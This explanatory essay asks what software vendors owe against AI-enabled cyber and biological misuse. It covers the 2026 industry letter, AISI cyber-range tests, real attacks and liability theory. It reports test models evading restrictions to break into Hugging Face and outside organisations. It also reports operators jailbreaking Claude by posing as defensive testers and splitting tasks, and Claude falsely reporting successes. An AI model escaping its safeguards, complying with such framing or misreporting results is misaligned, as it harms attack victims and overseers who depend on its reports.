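# Whether software vendors are responsible for providing tools against AI-enabled cyber and biological misuse

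## What are software vendors being asked to do about misuse of AI?

Artificial intelligence models can now find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. They can also help with parts of biological research, including designing proteins and genetic sequences. These capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can help both a hospital's security staff and a criminal who wants to shut down the hospital's computers, or both a vaccine laboratory and someone trying to make a pathogen. Much of the public dispute is about the companies that train the models. A related dispute is about firms that sell operating systems, security products, cloud services or synthetic DNA, whose products AI may have made easier to abuse through no decision of their own. Governments, AI companies and critics disagree about what those firms owe the public.

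The dispute involves five kinds of party. A model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains an AI model and decides how to release it. A vendor supplies software, a platform or a technical service that others depend on. A maintainer, often unpaid, looks after an open-source project, whose code anyone may read and reuse. An operator, such as a hospital, bank or water utility, runs software that others supply. Governments make rules, spend money, issue warnings and pursue attackers. These categories overlap. Google and Microsoft train AI models and also sell operating systems and cloud services that such models might be used to attack, so each has one set of duties as a developer and another as a vendor.

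### From flaw to break-in

Nearly all software contains mistakes. A mistake is a vulnerability if an attacker can use it, for example to read files or run commands that the system should block. A vulnerability is called a zero-day until the vendor has a fix for it. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, but only for those who install it. Many known flaws also have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies them in a public catalogue so that different organizations can be sure they mean the same flaw. The catalogue held more than 327,000 entries by April 2026.

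In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in another party's software reports it privately to whoever can fix it, and publishes it once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. The first report is private because publishing the flaw also informs attackers. Releasing a patch carries the same risk, since an attacker can study what the vendor changed, work out the flaw, and look for organisations that have not yet updated.

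Suppose an attacker who wants to get into a water utility gives a capable model the code of a remote-access product and asks for flaws. The model's developer can refuse, restrict the capability to vetted users, or watch for suspicious requests. These options don't work if the model is open-weight, because anyone can download it and the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw it. The product's vendor or maintainer can also search the code for flaws before an attacker does. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is based on this idea and gives selected companies early use of a powerful model.

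Next the attacker needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain access. The model developer has another chance to refuse to help, and the vendor can design the product so that an intruder gains little from any single flaw. Then the attacker looks for a utility that has not installed the patch. The utility can install it, and the vendor can help by making updates automatic and easy and by shipping safe settings. A government can warn the utility or pay for the engineer it lacks.

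Even entry does not finish the job. Frank (2026), in *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI’s Call for Collective Cyber Defense*, points out that intruders still need a path from where they land to whatever matters, and that excessive permissions and old trust relationships between systems supply it. Closing those paths falls mostly to the operator. (SpecterOps, the security company that Frank co-founded, sells tools for finding them.)

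In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing with reduced safeguards got around their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models. A blogger at the security site flyingpenguin notes that the models combined previously unknown bugs with credentials that had already leaked onto the internet. The same month, attackers targeted more than thirty community water systems in Minnesota. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, they knocked out the well and treatment plant until operators restored service. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *100+ companies call for collective AI cyber defense actions*, says nothing in the Minnesota attacks required the most capable AI models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* mentions an attack on US water systems that used an apparently AI-generated exploitation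 script. Both statements can be true, since an attacker may well use AI for a job that doesn't need it.

### From advice to laboratory

Biological misuse would involve different providers. Someone with harmful intent might first ask a general-purpose model for advice, then use a biological design tool (specialised software that predicts or designs proteins or genetic sequences) to work out a sequence. They would then order the DNA from a company that makes it and do the laboratory work.

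The model developer can decline to advise, and the maker of the design tool can limit what the tool will produce or who may use it. The company that sells the DNA can do synthesis screening, which means checking both the order and the customer before making or shipping anything. At the last stage, the laboratory's management and suppliers may notice something wrong. Governments can set rules for all of these parties.

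Most of the cyber vocabulary does not carry over to biological misuse. A software vendor that learns of a flaw can send every customer a patch within days, but a DNA seller cannot fix an order it has already shipped, so prevention depends almost entirely on checking orders beforehand. A physical order also gives the seller a chance to refuse a named customer, whereas an attacker who already has a copy of a program and a downloaded model may never need a company's approval.

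### Three demands under one word

People who say that vendors are "responsible" for AI misuse may mean that a vendor should make its own product safe, that it should supply defensive tools to others, including organisations that never bought anything from it, or that it should pay when someone is harmed. People tend to conflate these claims, but a person can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

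A company whose firewall protects a town's water plant could be asked to do three different things. It could make its own product safer by repairing a flaw in the firewall. It could supply a tool, such as a free AI scanner that looks for flaws in other manufacturers' pumps and controllers. Or it could pay for harm by compensating the town after an intruder gets through the firewall.

The grounds for each request differ. The company wrote the firewall, controls the code and profits from the sale, so hardly anyone disputes that it should fix the flaw. The scanner needs a separate argument, because it finds flaws in other people's work. Compensation depends on whether the firewall had a defect, whether the town had ignored a patch for six months, and whether the intruder would have found another way in. Meeting one request also doesn't satisfy the others. A vendor that hands out scanners while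 its firewall stays broken has done something useful, but it still needs to make the repair that only it can make.

These demands also differ in whether they impose a duty to act beforehand or liability afterwards. A duty to act applies even if no one ever attacks, so a regulator could fine a company for failing to act on a reported flaw that no intruder had used. Liability arises only after someone has been harmed, and it depends on who caused the harm. The familiar example is product liability, a producer's legal duty to compensate people harmed by a defective product. A firm that expects to pay for harm will probably take more care, but a legislature could impose either approach without the other. It could require security updates and forbid lawsuits, or let firms sell what they like and make them pay for any harm that results. Existing law mixes the two approaches. The European Union's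 NIS2 and DORA rules, for instance, already impose reporting and repair duties on some organisations.

### The August 2026 letter

The broadest recent attempt to divide up the work is OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter of 27 August 2026. More than 100 organisations signed at the outset. They included Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, the security company CrowdStrike, and Visa and Mastercard, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). A week later, OpenAI said more than 150 had signed.

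TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* notes that OpenAI had published its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in only the day before the letter. By then, Anthropic had also found that its own models had breached three outside organisations during tests. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had also raised the alarm in a joint warning in June, saying the time left was a matter of months.

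The letter argues that AI-enabled attacks will become far more common and more sophisticated within months, while the same technology gives defenders a brief chance to repair weaknesses that have built up for years. The signatories draw three principles from this: existing security practice will not be enough, more defenders need AI that is good at cyber work, and the response has to be collective. They then address four groups.

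They ask every organisation to make cyber defence an immediate priority for its leaders, to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and check that the fixes hold, and to raise the standard of what it buys, builds and deploys, including AI-written code. Where a system can't be shut down for patching, they want another safeguard in place. The demand that vendors make their own products safe rests mainly on the word "build", in a passage addressed to every organisation, so the same instruction applies to a utility that buys a faulty controller and to the manufacturer that designed it.

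The letter gives cybersecurity companies and technology partners the longest list of practical tasks. The signatories want them to test defences continuously against the strongest AI, and to make AI-powered protection usable by the operators of critical infrastructure, with people on hand to install it. They also want these firms to help equipment manufacturers issue patches and interim guidance, and to share what they know about threats. Most of these tasks involve supplying tools and help to others. The letter also includes a sensible way to measure results: how many organisations have protection, how fast they contain attacks, and whether the fixes work.

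The signatories want governments to coordinate the response, share intelligence and fund defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. They also want governments to speed the growth of trusted access programmes, which give vetted defenders capabilities withheld from the public, and to impose consequences on attackers. They want frontier AI companies to provide model access, "significant funding", training and hands-on support. The companies should also make AI agents' actions traceable, pay for authorised testing, private disclosure and verified fixes, and share the results with open-source maintainers and others.

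The signatories propose consequences only for attackers. Their text does not address compensation from vendors whose products let intruders in or from developers whose models carry out intrusions. No signatory committed to delaying or withholding a model. TechInformed found no deadlines, binding requirements or investment amounts attached to the requests, and no indication of which signatory would provide what. The signatories propose a way to measure progress but set no target and name no one to do the measuring.

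OpenAI made some promises of its own alongside the letter. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* lists subsidised access to its cyber models, a programme for testing companies' defences through authorised partners, and continued publication of security tools and findings. On 3 September, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it hopes defenders will use within six months. This partly answers the complaint about missing sums, but only for one of the more than 150 signatories.

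### Who is selling the remedy?

Critics mostly accepted the warning but objected to who was giving it. In Engadget's *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter*, Washenko (2026) thought the letter read like a commercial for AI-powered protection from the companies that had caused the trouble. JB Branch of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen went further in the group's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, accusing the AI companies of lobbying against safeguards and then asking for help. He called for binding rules, independent oversight and accountability. Accountability may include paying for harm, but he did not say so, and he was referring to the companies that build the models.

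Security practitioners had narrower objections. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that the exercise felt like "infosec marketing theater" and asked why firms that earn billions from security customers do not simply give threat intelligence to towns that cannot pay. Jake Williams of IANS Research, cited in CPO Magazine's *OpenAI*, suspects the AI laboratories of using an admission of their own containment failures to suggest that AI break-ins are inevitable, which he does not believe.

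The blogger at flyingpenguin checked the 116 signatories, verified 108, and found many companies that sell security products but no hospitals, water utilities or governments. The count is useful, but the commentary goes too far. The blogger says that no operator of the internet's backbone signed, yet the post's own table lists Lumen and Deutsche Telekom. The post also ends by recommending a rival tool. OpenAI says that the longer September list includes critical infrastructure organisations.

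Seemant Sehgal, chief executive of the security firm BreachLock, probably put the objection best, again in Global Security Mag. The companies that ask governments to fund AI defences would receive much of the money, he says, and some of them also build the models that strengthen the attackers. He adds that this does not make the warning wrong. It does make the proposed remedy suspect, and he offers a way to test it: see whether hospitals and utilities get money to spend on whatever they need, or a discount on particular vendors' products. By that test OpenAI's billion dollars is a discount. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes it as credits, access and training rather than cash, with no list price from which to judge its worth. (Sehgal and several of the other critics sell security services too, so the conflict of interest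 is not all on one side.)

The signatories reply that nobody can do this alone. OpenAI wrote in September that "no single company can secure the systems we all depend on." As part of the case, OpenAI argued in its April 2026 cybersecurity action plan that advanced cyber capability would not stay with a few American laboratories for long, because techniques spread and open-source alternatives improve. If so, restraint by one developer would do little more than delay the problem, and somebody would still have to repair vulnerable systems such as old hospital servers.

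Frank also argues from experience that widely shared knowledge of attacks ends up helping defence, though he wants authorisation and safeguards around the new models. Years ago researchers published PowerView, a tool that showed how an intruder could map the privileged accounts in a company's Windows network. Defenders used it to reproduce attacks and develop ways to detect them, and it led to BloodHound, a program that displays the chains of permissions an intruder would follow. Peterson, writing for the security vendor Sophos in *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, describes cyber defence as "a shared responsibility". Both men's companies take part in OpenAI's Daybreak programme.

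It seems hard to deny that many parties have to act, but calling the responsibility "shared" settles very little about vendors, because the burden could be divided in any way, including one in which the water utility carries most of it. The question of how to divide it came up quickly in the Hugging Face affair, in which OpenAI's own models did the breaking in during OpenAI's own test. On 2 September the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complaining of security errors both by OpenAI and in the third-party software it had relied on.

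The August letter doesn't cover biology, where the demands fall on different vendors. In June 2026, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed a public letter on biological misuse, which The Independent's *Sam Altman joins rivals in call to prevent AI-developed bioweapons* (2026) reports. They backed rules that would require companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The heads of the AI companies thus wanted legal requirements for DNA sellers, while the letter their firms signed in August, about software that some of them sell, contained only voluntary measures. Some AI laboratories have also asked governments to regulate them, as The Irish Times notes. There may be a good reason for the difference, since a seller can inspect each DNA order, while a software flaw can sit unnoticed in many machines.

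## How much does AI add to the danger?

The case for asking more of vendors depends partly on how much AI helps attackers. If attackers do what they did in 2023 but somewhat faster, patches, strong logins and backups may still be enough, provided people use them. If a model can break into a well-maintained network by itself, an operator who has followed all the usual advice is still exposed, and it is more reasonable to ask vendors for new tools. There is far more evidence about cyber misuse than about biological misuse. Testers can run a model on a simulated network and count the break-ins, whereas a proper biological test needs people, a laboratory and weeks of work.

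### Simulated break-ins

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models, often before their release. It builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. In one of them, "The Last Ones", a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates the job would take a person 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in.

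No model had finished the range before April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so that month in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the range, in 2 of 10 attempts in the early results covered by Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and 3 of 10 in AISI's later figures. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the gap between three and six could be luck, but the change from none to several is harder to attribute to chance.

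The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed, but it got stuck on the ordinary office systems before properly reaching the industrial part.

These scores depend on how much computing the testers pay for. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 and found that each doubling of the computing budget added roughly the same amount of progress, with no plateau observed. An attacker with a larger budget than AISI's could therefore probably get further.

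However, "The Last Ones" is an easy target. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend. The rate is uncertain because AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more and has timed few people on them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test had few tasks left that were hard enough to challenge it.

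In response, AISI built a harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security. The range has separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. AISI did not deliberately build in a route for attackers. The models started without login details and had to recover the scrambled password of the research domain's main administrator.

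AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a cyber range, and told reporters that a model solved it "the first time we used it", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

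This is a large step up from April, but the test had serious limitations. The models ran without their usual safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts. A Windows feature that protects stored login details was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old machines. AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break through to first. So Zero Energy, like the earlier range, mostly shows what a model can do once it has access to a network.

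The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems a fair description of the models' skill, since a bigger budget or a human guide would probably help them. It is less convincing as a description of what an attacker would achieve against a network with competent staff. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, made a similar distinction, saying the test did not show that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* points out that the simulated network may well be more secure than many live ones.

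A more direct measure for a vendor is whether a model can break the vendor's own product. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, comes closer to measuring this in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It gave the model real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Some challenges required the model to find a new vulnerability, and others to exploit a known one. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are rough. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite", so the best products still withstood both.

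### What attackers have done

The best-known real case predates these models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The human operators chose the targets and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. The group broke into a few of its targets.

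Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. That estimate measures effort, so it doesn't show how many of the same break-ins a skilled team would have managed without Claude. The group relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools. Claude also reported successes it had not had, offering login details that did not work and presenting public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic is the only source for nearly all of this, and it did not publish the technical traces that would have let other defenders look for the same group.

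By late 2026, attackers no longer needed a state's backing to work this way. They could download "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that connect a language model to conventional hacking tools and let it plan a step, run it, read the result and try again. One of them, ARTEX, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. Its creator said it was for authorised testing and removed it in October after widespread abuse, but copies still circulate. The FBI warned on 13 November that some ARTEX intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and that the tool let people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

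The attacks have done real damage, though reports disagree about its extent in one case. An attack on South Korean banks exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. In another case, attackers used a backup product from the software vendor ConnectWise to target its customers' accounts. Infosecurity Magazine writes that this "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, which draws on the same FBI notice, mentions only attempted sign-ins. The second account seems correct, since iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* also describes the 2,250 as attempts. It attributes that figure to Microsoft and adds that the security firm Huntress found at least 162 actual compromises.

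That is a success rate of about 7%. A Chinese espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda did no better, using ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and getting into at least nine. Both counts are minimums, and neither shows how many organisations the same attackers would have broken into by hand. Still, they are consistent with AI attacks failing most of the time, which hardly matters because trying again takes so little effort.

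Government agencies describe the change similarly. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said on 30 November that it had responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks in federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. CISA said the frameworks change only the speed and scale of attackers' work, not their methods or the vulnerabilities they target, according to the statement quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 and also found that the weaknesses were not new.

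CISA has not said how many incidents it has handled or how each one began, so it is unclear what share of these intrusions used a flaw that already had a patch. An older figure gives a rough upper limit. In its 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, the telecommunications company Verizon found that attackers first got in through a software flaw in about 20% of breaches. Some of those flaws were zero-days, so flaws with patches must account for less than 20%. Stolen login details accounted for 22%. If those proportions still hold, perfect patching would not prevent most breaches, and a vendor could do as much good by making strong logins the default.

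People also sometimes blame AI for attacks before anyone has confirmed its role. In late November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions, had to take services offline after a cyberattack. Pylas (2026), in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*, reported that payments continued and that the department had no evidence of compromised personal data. Two days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated AI tools, according to Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*. He may be right, but the investigation had not finished, and criminals had fast automated scripts long before they had language models.

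### Novices in a laboratory

The evidence on biology is thinner and points in more than one direction. In December 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology summarised two years of AISI's tests in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. It said that models now outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work once beyond their reach. The headline finding includes no figure for the laboratory claim, which matters far more than the knowledge tests because people can know a procedure and still fail to carry it out.

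*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports the most direct test of this question. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with large language models or with the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, they attempted five physical tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The investigators registered their plan in advance and did not know which group each participant was in.

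In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. That is about four people compared with five, so the difference isn't meaningful. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but even that fell just short of statistical significance.

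Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made them about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so the estimate is only suggestive.

People who think the biological danger is exaggerated can fairly cite this trial. Models that did very well on written biology tests gave beginners at most modest help with the physical work, so a higher score on the next written test may not mean much. The participants also did not have to do everything a real attacker would, such as obtaining dangerous material unnoticed.

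But the trial can't settle the matter for later models. So few people finished the sequence that it could easily have missed a real effect, and the interval includes a large one. The trial also tested systems from mid-2025, and in cyber, the one field where AISI has run comparable tests month after month, models improved enormously in a year. Novices' laboratory skill may not improve as quickly, because a model can't do the physical work for them. Nobody has published a similar trial with 2026 models, though, so we don't know how much those models would help. Trained biologists are also a concern. They already have the manual skills that the participants lacked, and may gain more from good advice on what to try.

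Anthropic addressed that more capable group in its June 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements are consistent with the trial, because a well-funded team with trained staff differs greatly from a beginner. However, these are a developer's judgements about its own product, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

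A developer's decision to add safeguards is even weaker evidence that AI adds to the danger. OpenAI began treating a model as "High" risk in biology in July 2025. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

### Cheap steps and hard ones

In cyber, AI lets attackers examine a target closely with little effort. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable victims, while everyone else got crude automated scans. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that AI agents remove that limit, because they can search anyone's forgotten web addresses, old interfaces and custom programs. If he is right, small organisations can no longer rely on obscurity to protect them. AI has also made it easy to chain known weaknesses together and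 to write scripts that do so.

Avoiding notice is still hard, at least for now. The current frameworks are noisy, and Ireland's cyber agency expects them to blunder into decoy systems that defenders set up to catch intruders. The trouble is that noticing an attack isn't enough. An alert may arrive in seconds, Roth says, while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. John Harmon of the security vendor Elastic told MeriTalk that attackers use stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. (His company sells the kind of automation he recommends, but the mismatch is plain enough without his figure.)

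Breaking into the best-built products also remains hard. Vendors have the most control over this step, and security vendors supply many of the tools for detecting and containing an intruder. Operators are mainly responsible for the weaknesses that have become easy to exploit, such as an old server left on the internet or a missing patch, though vendors' defaults affect those too.

In biology, AI has made expert knowledge much easier to get, but the need for practical skill and physical materials such as DNA remains an obstacle. Software vendors have less reason to expect the difficult steps in an attack to stay difficult. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027, and that he advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, which they can do only if the vendor has a patch ready.

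## Why might a vendor owe protection against attacks that others carry out?

Operators depend on vendors for patches, but that doesn't show that a vendor owes anyone a patch, since a criminal or a foreign state does the harm, perhaps with an AI model that another company built. People give four main reasons why the vendor might still have a duty: it shipped the flaw, only it can fix the flaw for everyone, it profits from customers who depend on it, and it can prevent the loss more cheaply than others can. These reasons often apply to the same company, so people tend to treat them as one. But only some of them apply when the software belongs to an unpaid maintainer, or when the vendor sells DNA.

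### Shipping the flaw

A vendor might owe protection because it supplied the flaw that an intruder needs. The Cato Institute's *Products Liability Gathering Storm* describes how courts traditionally did not let people who had helped cause an injury escape liability merely because a third party's conduct had also contributed. Under the same tradition, however, victims who deliberately ran a known risk bore the loss alone, so a utility that had ignored a patch for six months could be left with the full loss from an attack.

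Almost everyone who writes about software accepts that some mistakes are inevitable, so a flaw alone can't prove much. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) compares two disasters that each cost about $10 billion. In 2017, hackers backed by the Russian state put the NotPetya malware into accounting software from the Ukrainian company Linkos Group. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that disabled their computers, with no attacker involved. Commentators largely agree that Linkos could not have kept out such a skilled opponent and that CrowdStrike had cut corners.

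Both companies' software did enormous damage, but CrowdStrike seems more to blame. This suggests that carelessness is what matters morally, and that a vendor's contribution to harm gives it a duty to build carefully and repair the flaws it learns about. That duty doesn't include providing scanners for other manufacturers' products.

### Being able to fix it for everyone

A water utility usually can't rewrite its remote-access software, and if it could, it would protect only itself. The vendor can write one patch for every customer. *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) describes two Dutch court rulings that show why this difference might matter. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side. In 1948 the Supreme Court held that when a third joins them, all three are fully responsible, because any of them can easily correct the situation. But in a 1931 case, where a fourth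 boat had moored beside three others on a river with a limit of three, the court held only the fourth responsible. The other three would have found it much harder to correct the situation.

A vendor with automatic updates is like one of the cyclists. A manufacturer whose old pump controllers can't receive updates is more like one of the first three boats, although it chose to build the controllers that way.

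This argument would make capable people responsible for too much. A skilled stranger could repair a flaw in open-source code, and a rich security company could protect thousands of towns, but we don't usually think that being able to help makes someone responsible. Musser notes that duties to protect people from third parties tend to depend on a special relationship, such as a landlord's with a tenant. A vendor has a relationship with its customers and often has sole control of the code, so it probably owes them patches. The case that it owes free tools to people who never bought anything from it is much weaker.

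Researchers have also disagreed about how much fixing one flaw helps, a debate Anderson and Moore reviewed in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006). Rescorla argued that when a program has many hidden flaws, removing one barely affects an attacker's chance of finding another, while the patch reveals the flaw to attackers. Ozment studied the operating system FreeBSD and found that people were likely to rediscover the same flaws, so fixing a flaw does deprive attackers of one they might have found. If many people now run similar AI models on the same code, rediscovery will probably become more common, which will make fixing flaws promptly more important.

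### Profiting from dependence

A third argument is about fairness. In 1968 the American judge Henry Friendly wrote that a business "cannot justly disclaim responsibility for accidents" that are characteristic of its activities. Keating (1997) defends this idea in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, arguing that those who benefit from a risky activity should bear the cost of the injuries it causes, even when nobody was careless. For a product, those people are the sellers, who profit from it, and the buyers, who use it and pay their share of the cost through the price. Break-ins are surely characteristic of selling software that connects to the internet.

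The legal theorist George Fletcher objects that spreading losses like this is a way of distributing wealth, whereas liability should depend on what people have done, not on who they are. Keating agrees that liability should depend on what people have done, but replies that the business has exposed others to a risk for its own gain. That seems a good answer.

However, Keating's argument applies when a business can spread the cost among those who benefit, which is difficult for software vendors. One flaw can hit thousands of firms at once, so the claims arrive together. Anderson and Moore thought that if the law transferred software risks to vendors, Microsoft would be unlikely to get insurance. The fairness argument also has little force against a maintainer who earns nothing, even if the code is widely used, and applies better to the companies that sell products containing it.

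### Preventing the loss most cheaply

The fourth argument comes from *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) by Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and later a judge. Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* calls it the most important work in fifty years on the theory of tort law, which decides when one person must compensate another for harm. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* summarises the central idea that, in some situations, the party that can prevent or remedy a problem most cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider, should pay to do so. In *Neologisms Revisited* (2005), Calabresi wrote that the book's first aim was to reduce the sum of accident costs and safety costs. A society with that aim would not try to prevent every accident, because some precautions cost more than the harm they prevent.

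Judge Learned Hand had already set out a similar test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in a busy harbour and sank. Workers from other companies had retied its ropes (Casebriefs, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*), but its owner had no attendant aboard. Hand said the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner should take the precaution if B is less than P times L. If a precaution removes only part of the risk, it is fair to compare its burden with only the part of the expected loss that it averts.

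Here is an invented example. Suppose 10,000 operators use a product with the same flaw, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an attacker who exploits it. The expected loss is:

10,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $100 million a year

The vendor can write a fix for $200,000. Only 60% of operators install it, so it averts $60 million in losses, 300 times its cost.

Now suppose the attackers rely on an AI model whose developer could add a safeguard for $2 million. The safeguard would stop 40% of attacks, but only for four months, after which attackers would find another model. Without the vendor's fix, it would avert:

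$100 million × 0.4 × 4/12 = about $13 million

With the fix in place, only $40 million of expected loss remains, so the safeguard averts about $5 million, which is still more than the $2 million it costs.

The vendor can prevent the harm at far lower cost than anyone else, but the developer should act too. If everyone left the job to the vendor, society would save $2 million on the safeguard but lose about $5 million to attackers. Operators also have a duty to install the fix if it costs less than the loss it would avoid. An operator without the fix faces an expected loss of up to $10,000 a year, so a hospital that would have to spend $50,000 a year to keep an old scanner running with the fix might reasonably refuse.

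These duties depend on one another. If 85% of operators installed the fix, the safeguard would avert only $2 million in losses, just enough to cover its cost. At higher installation rates, the developer could reasonably leave the safeguard out. Each party therefore has an incentive to say that the others should do more.

In 1972, Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed a test for strict liability, under which a party pays even if it was not careless, and preferred it to Hand's test. The least-cost avoider is a way to choose who should bear a cost, whereas several parties can fail Hand's test by taking too little care.

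Any such calculation depends on numbers that nobody knows well. The economist Mario Rizzo, whose argument appears in *The Economics of Strict Liability*, thinks that technological change makes it impossible for courts to identify reliably which party could prevent harm more cheaply. AI strengthens his point because the chance of attack can change within months. Still, some cases don't need precise numbers. In the invented example, the vendor's fix would be worth its cost even if attacks were 100 times rarer, while the developer's safeguard, once the fix is in place, would not be worth its cost if attacks were just three times rarer.

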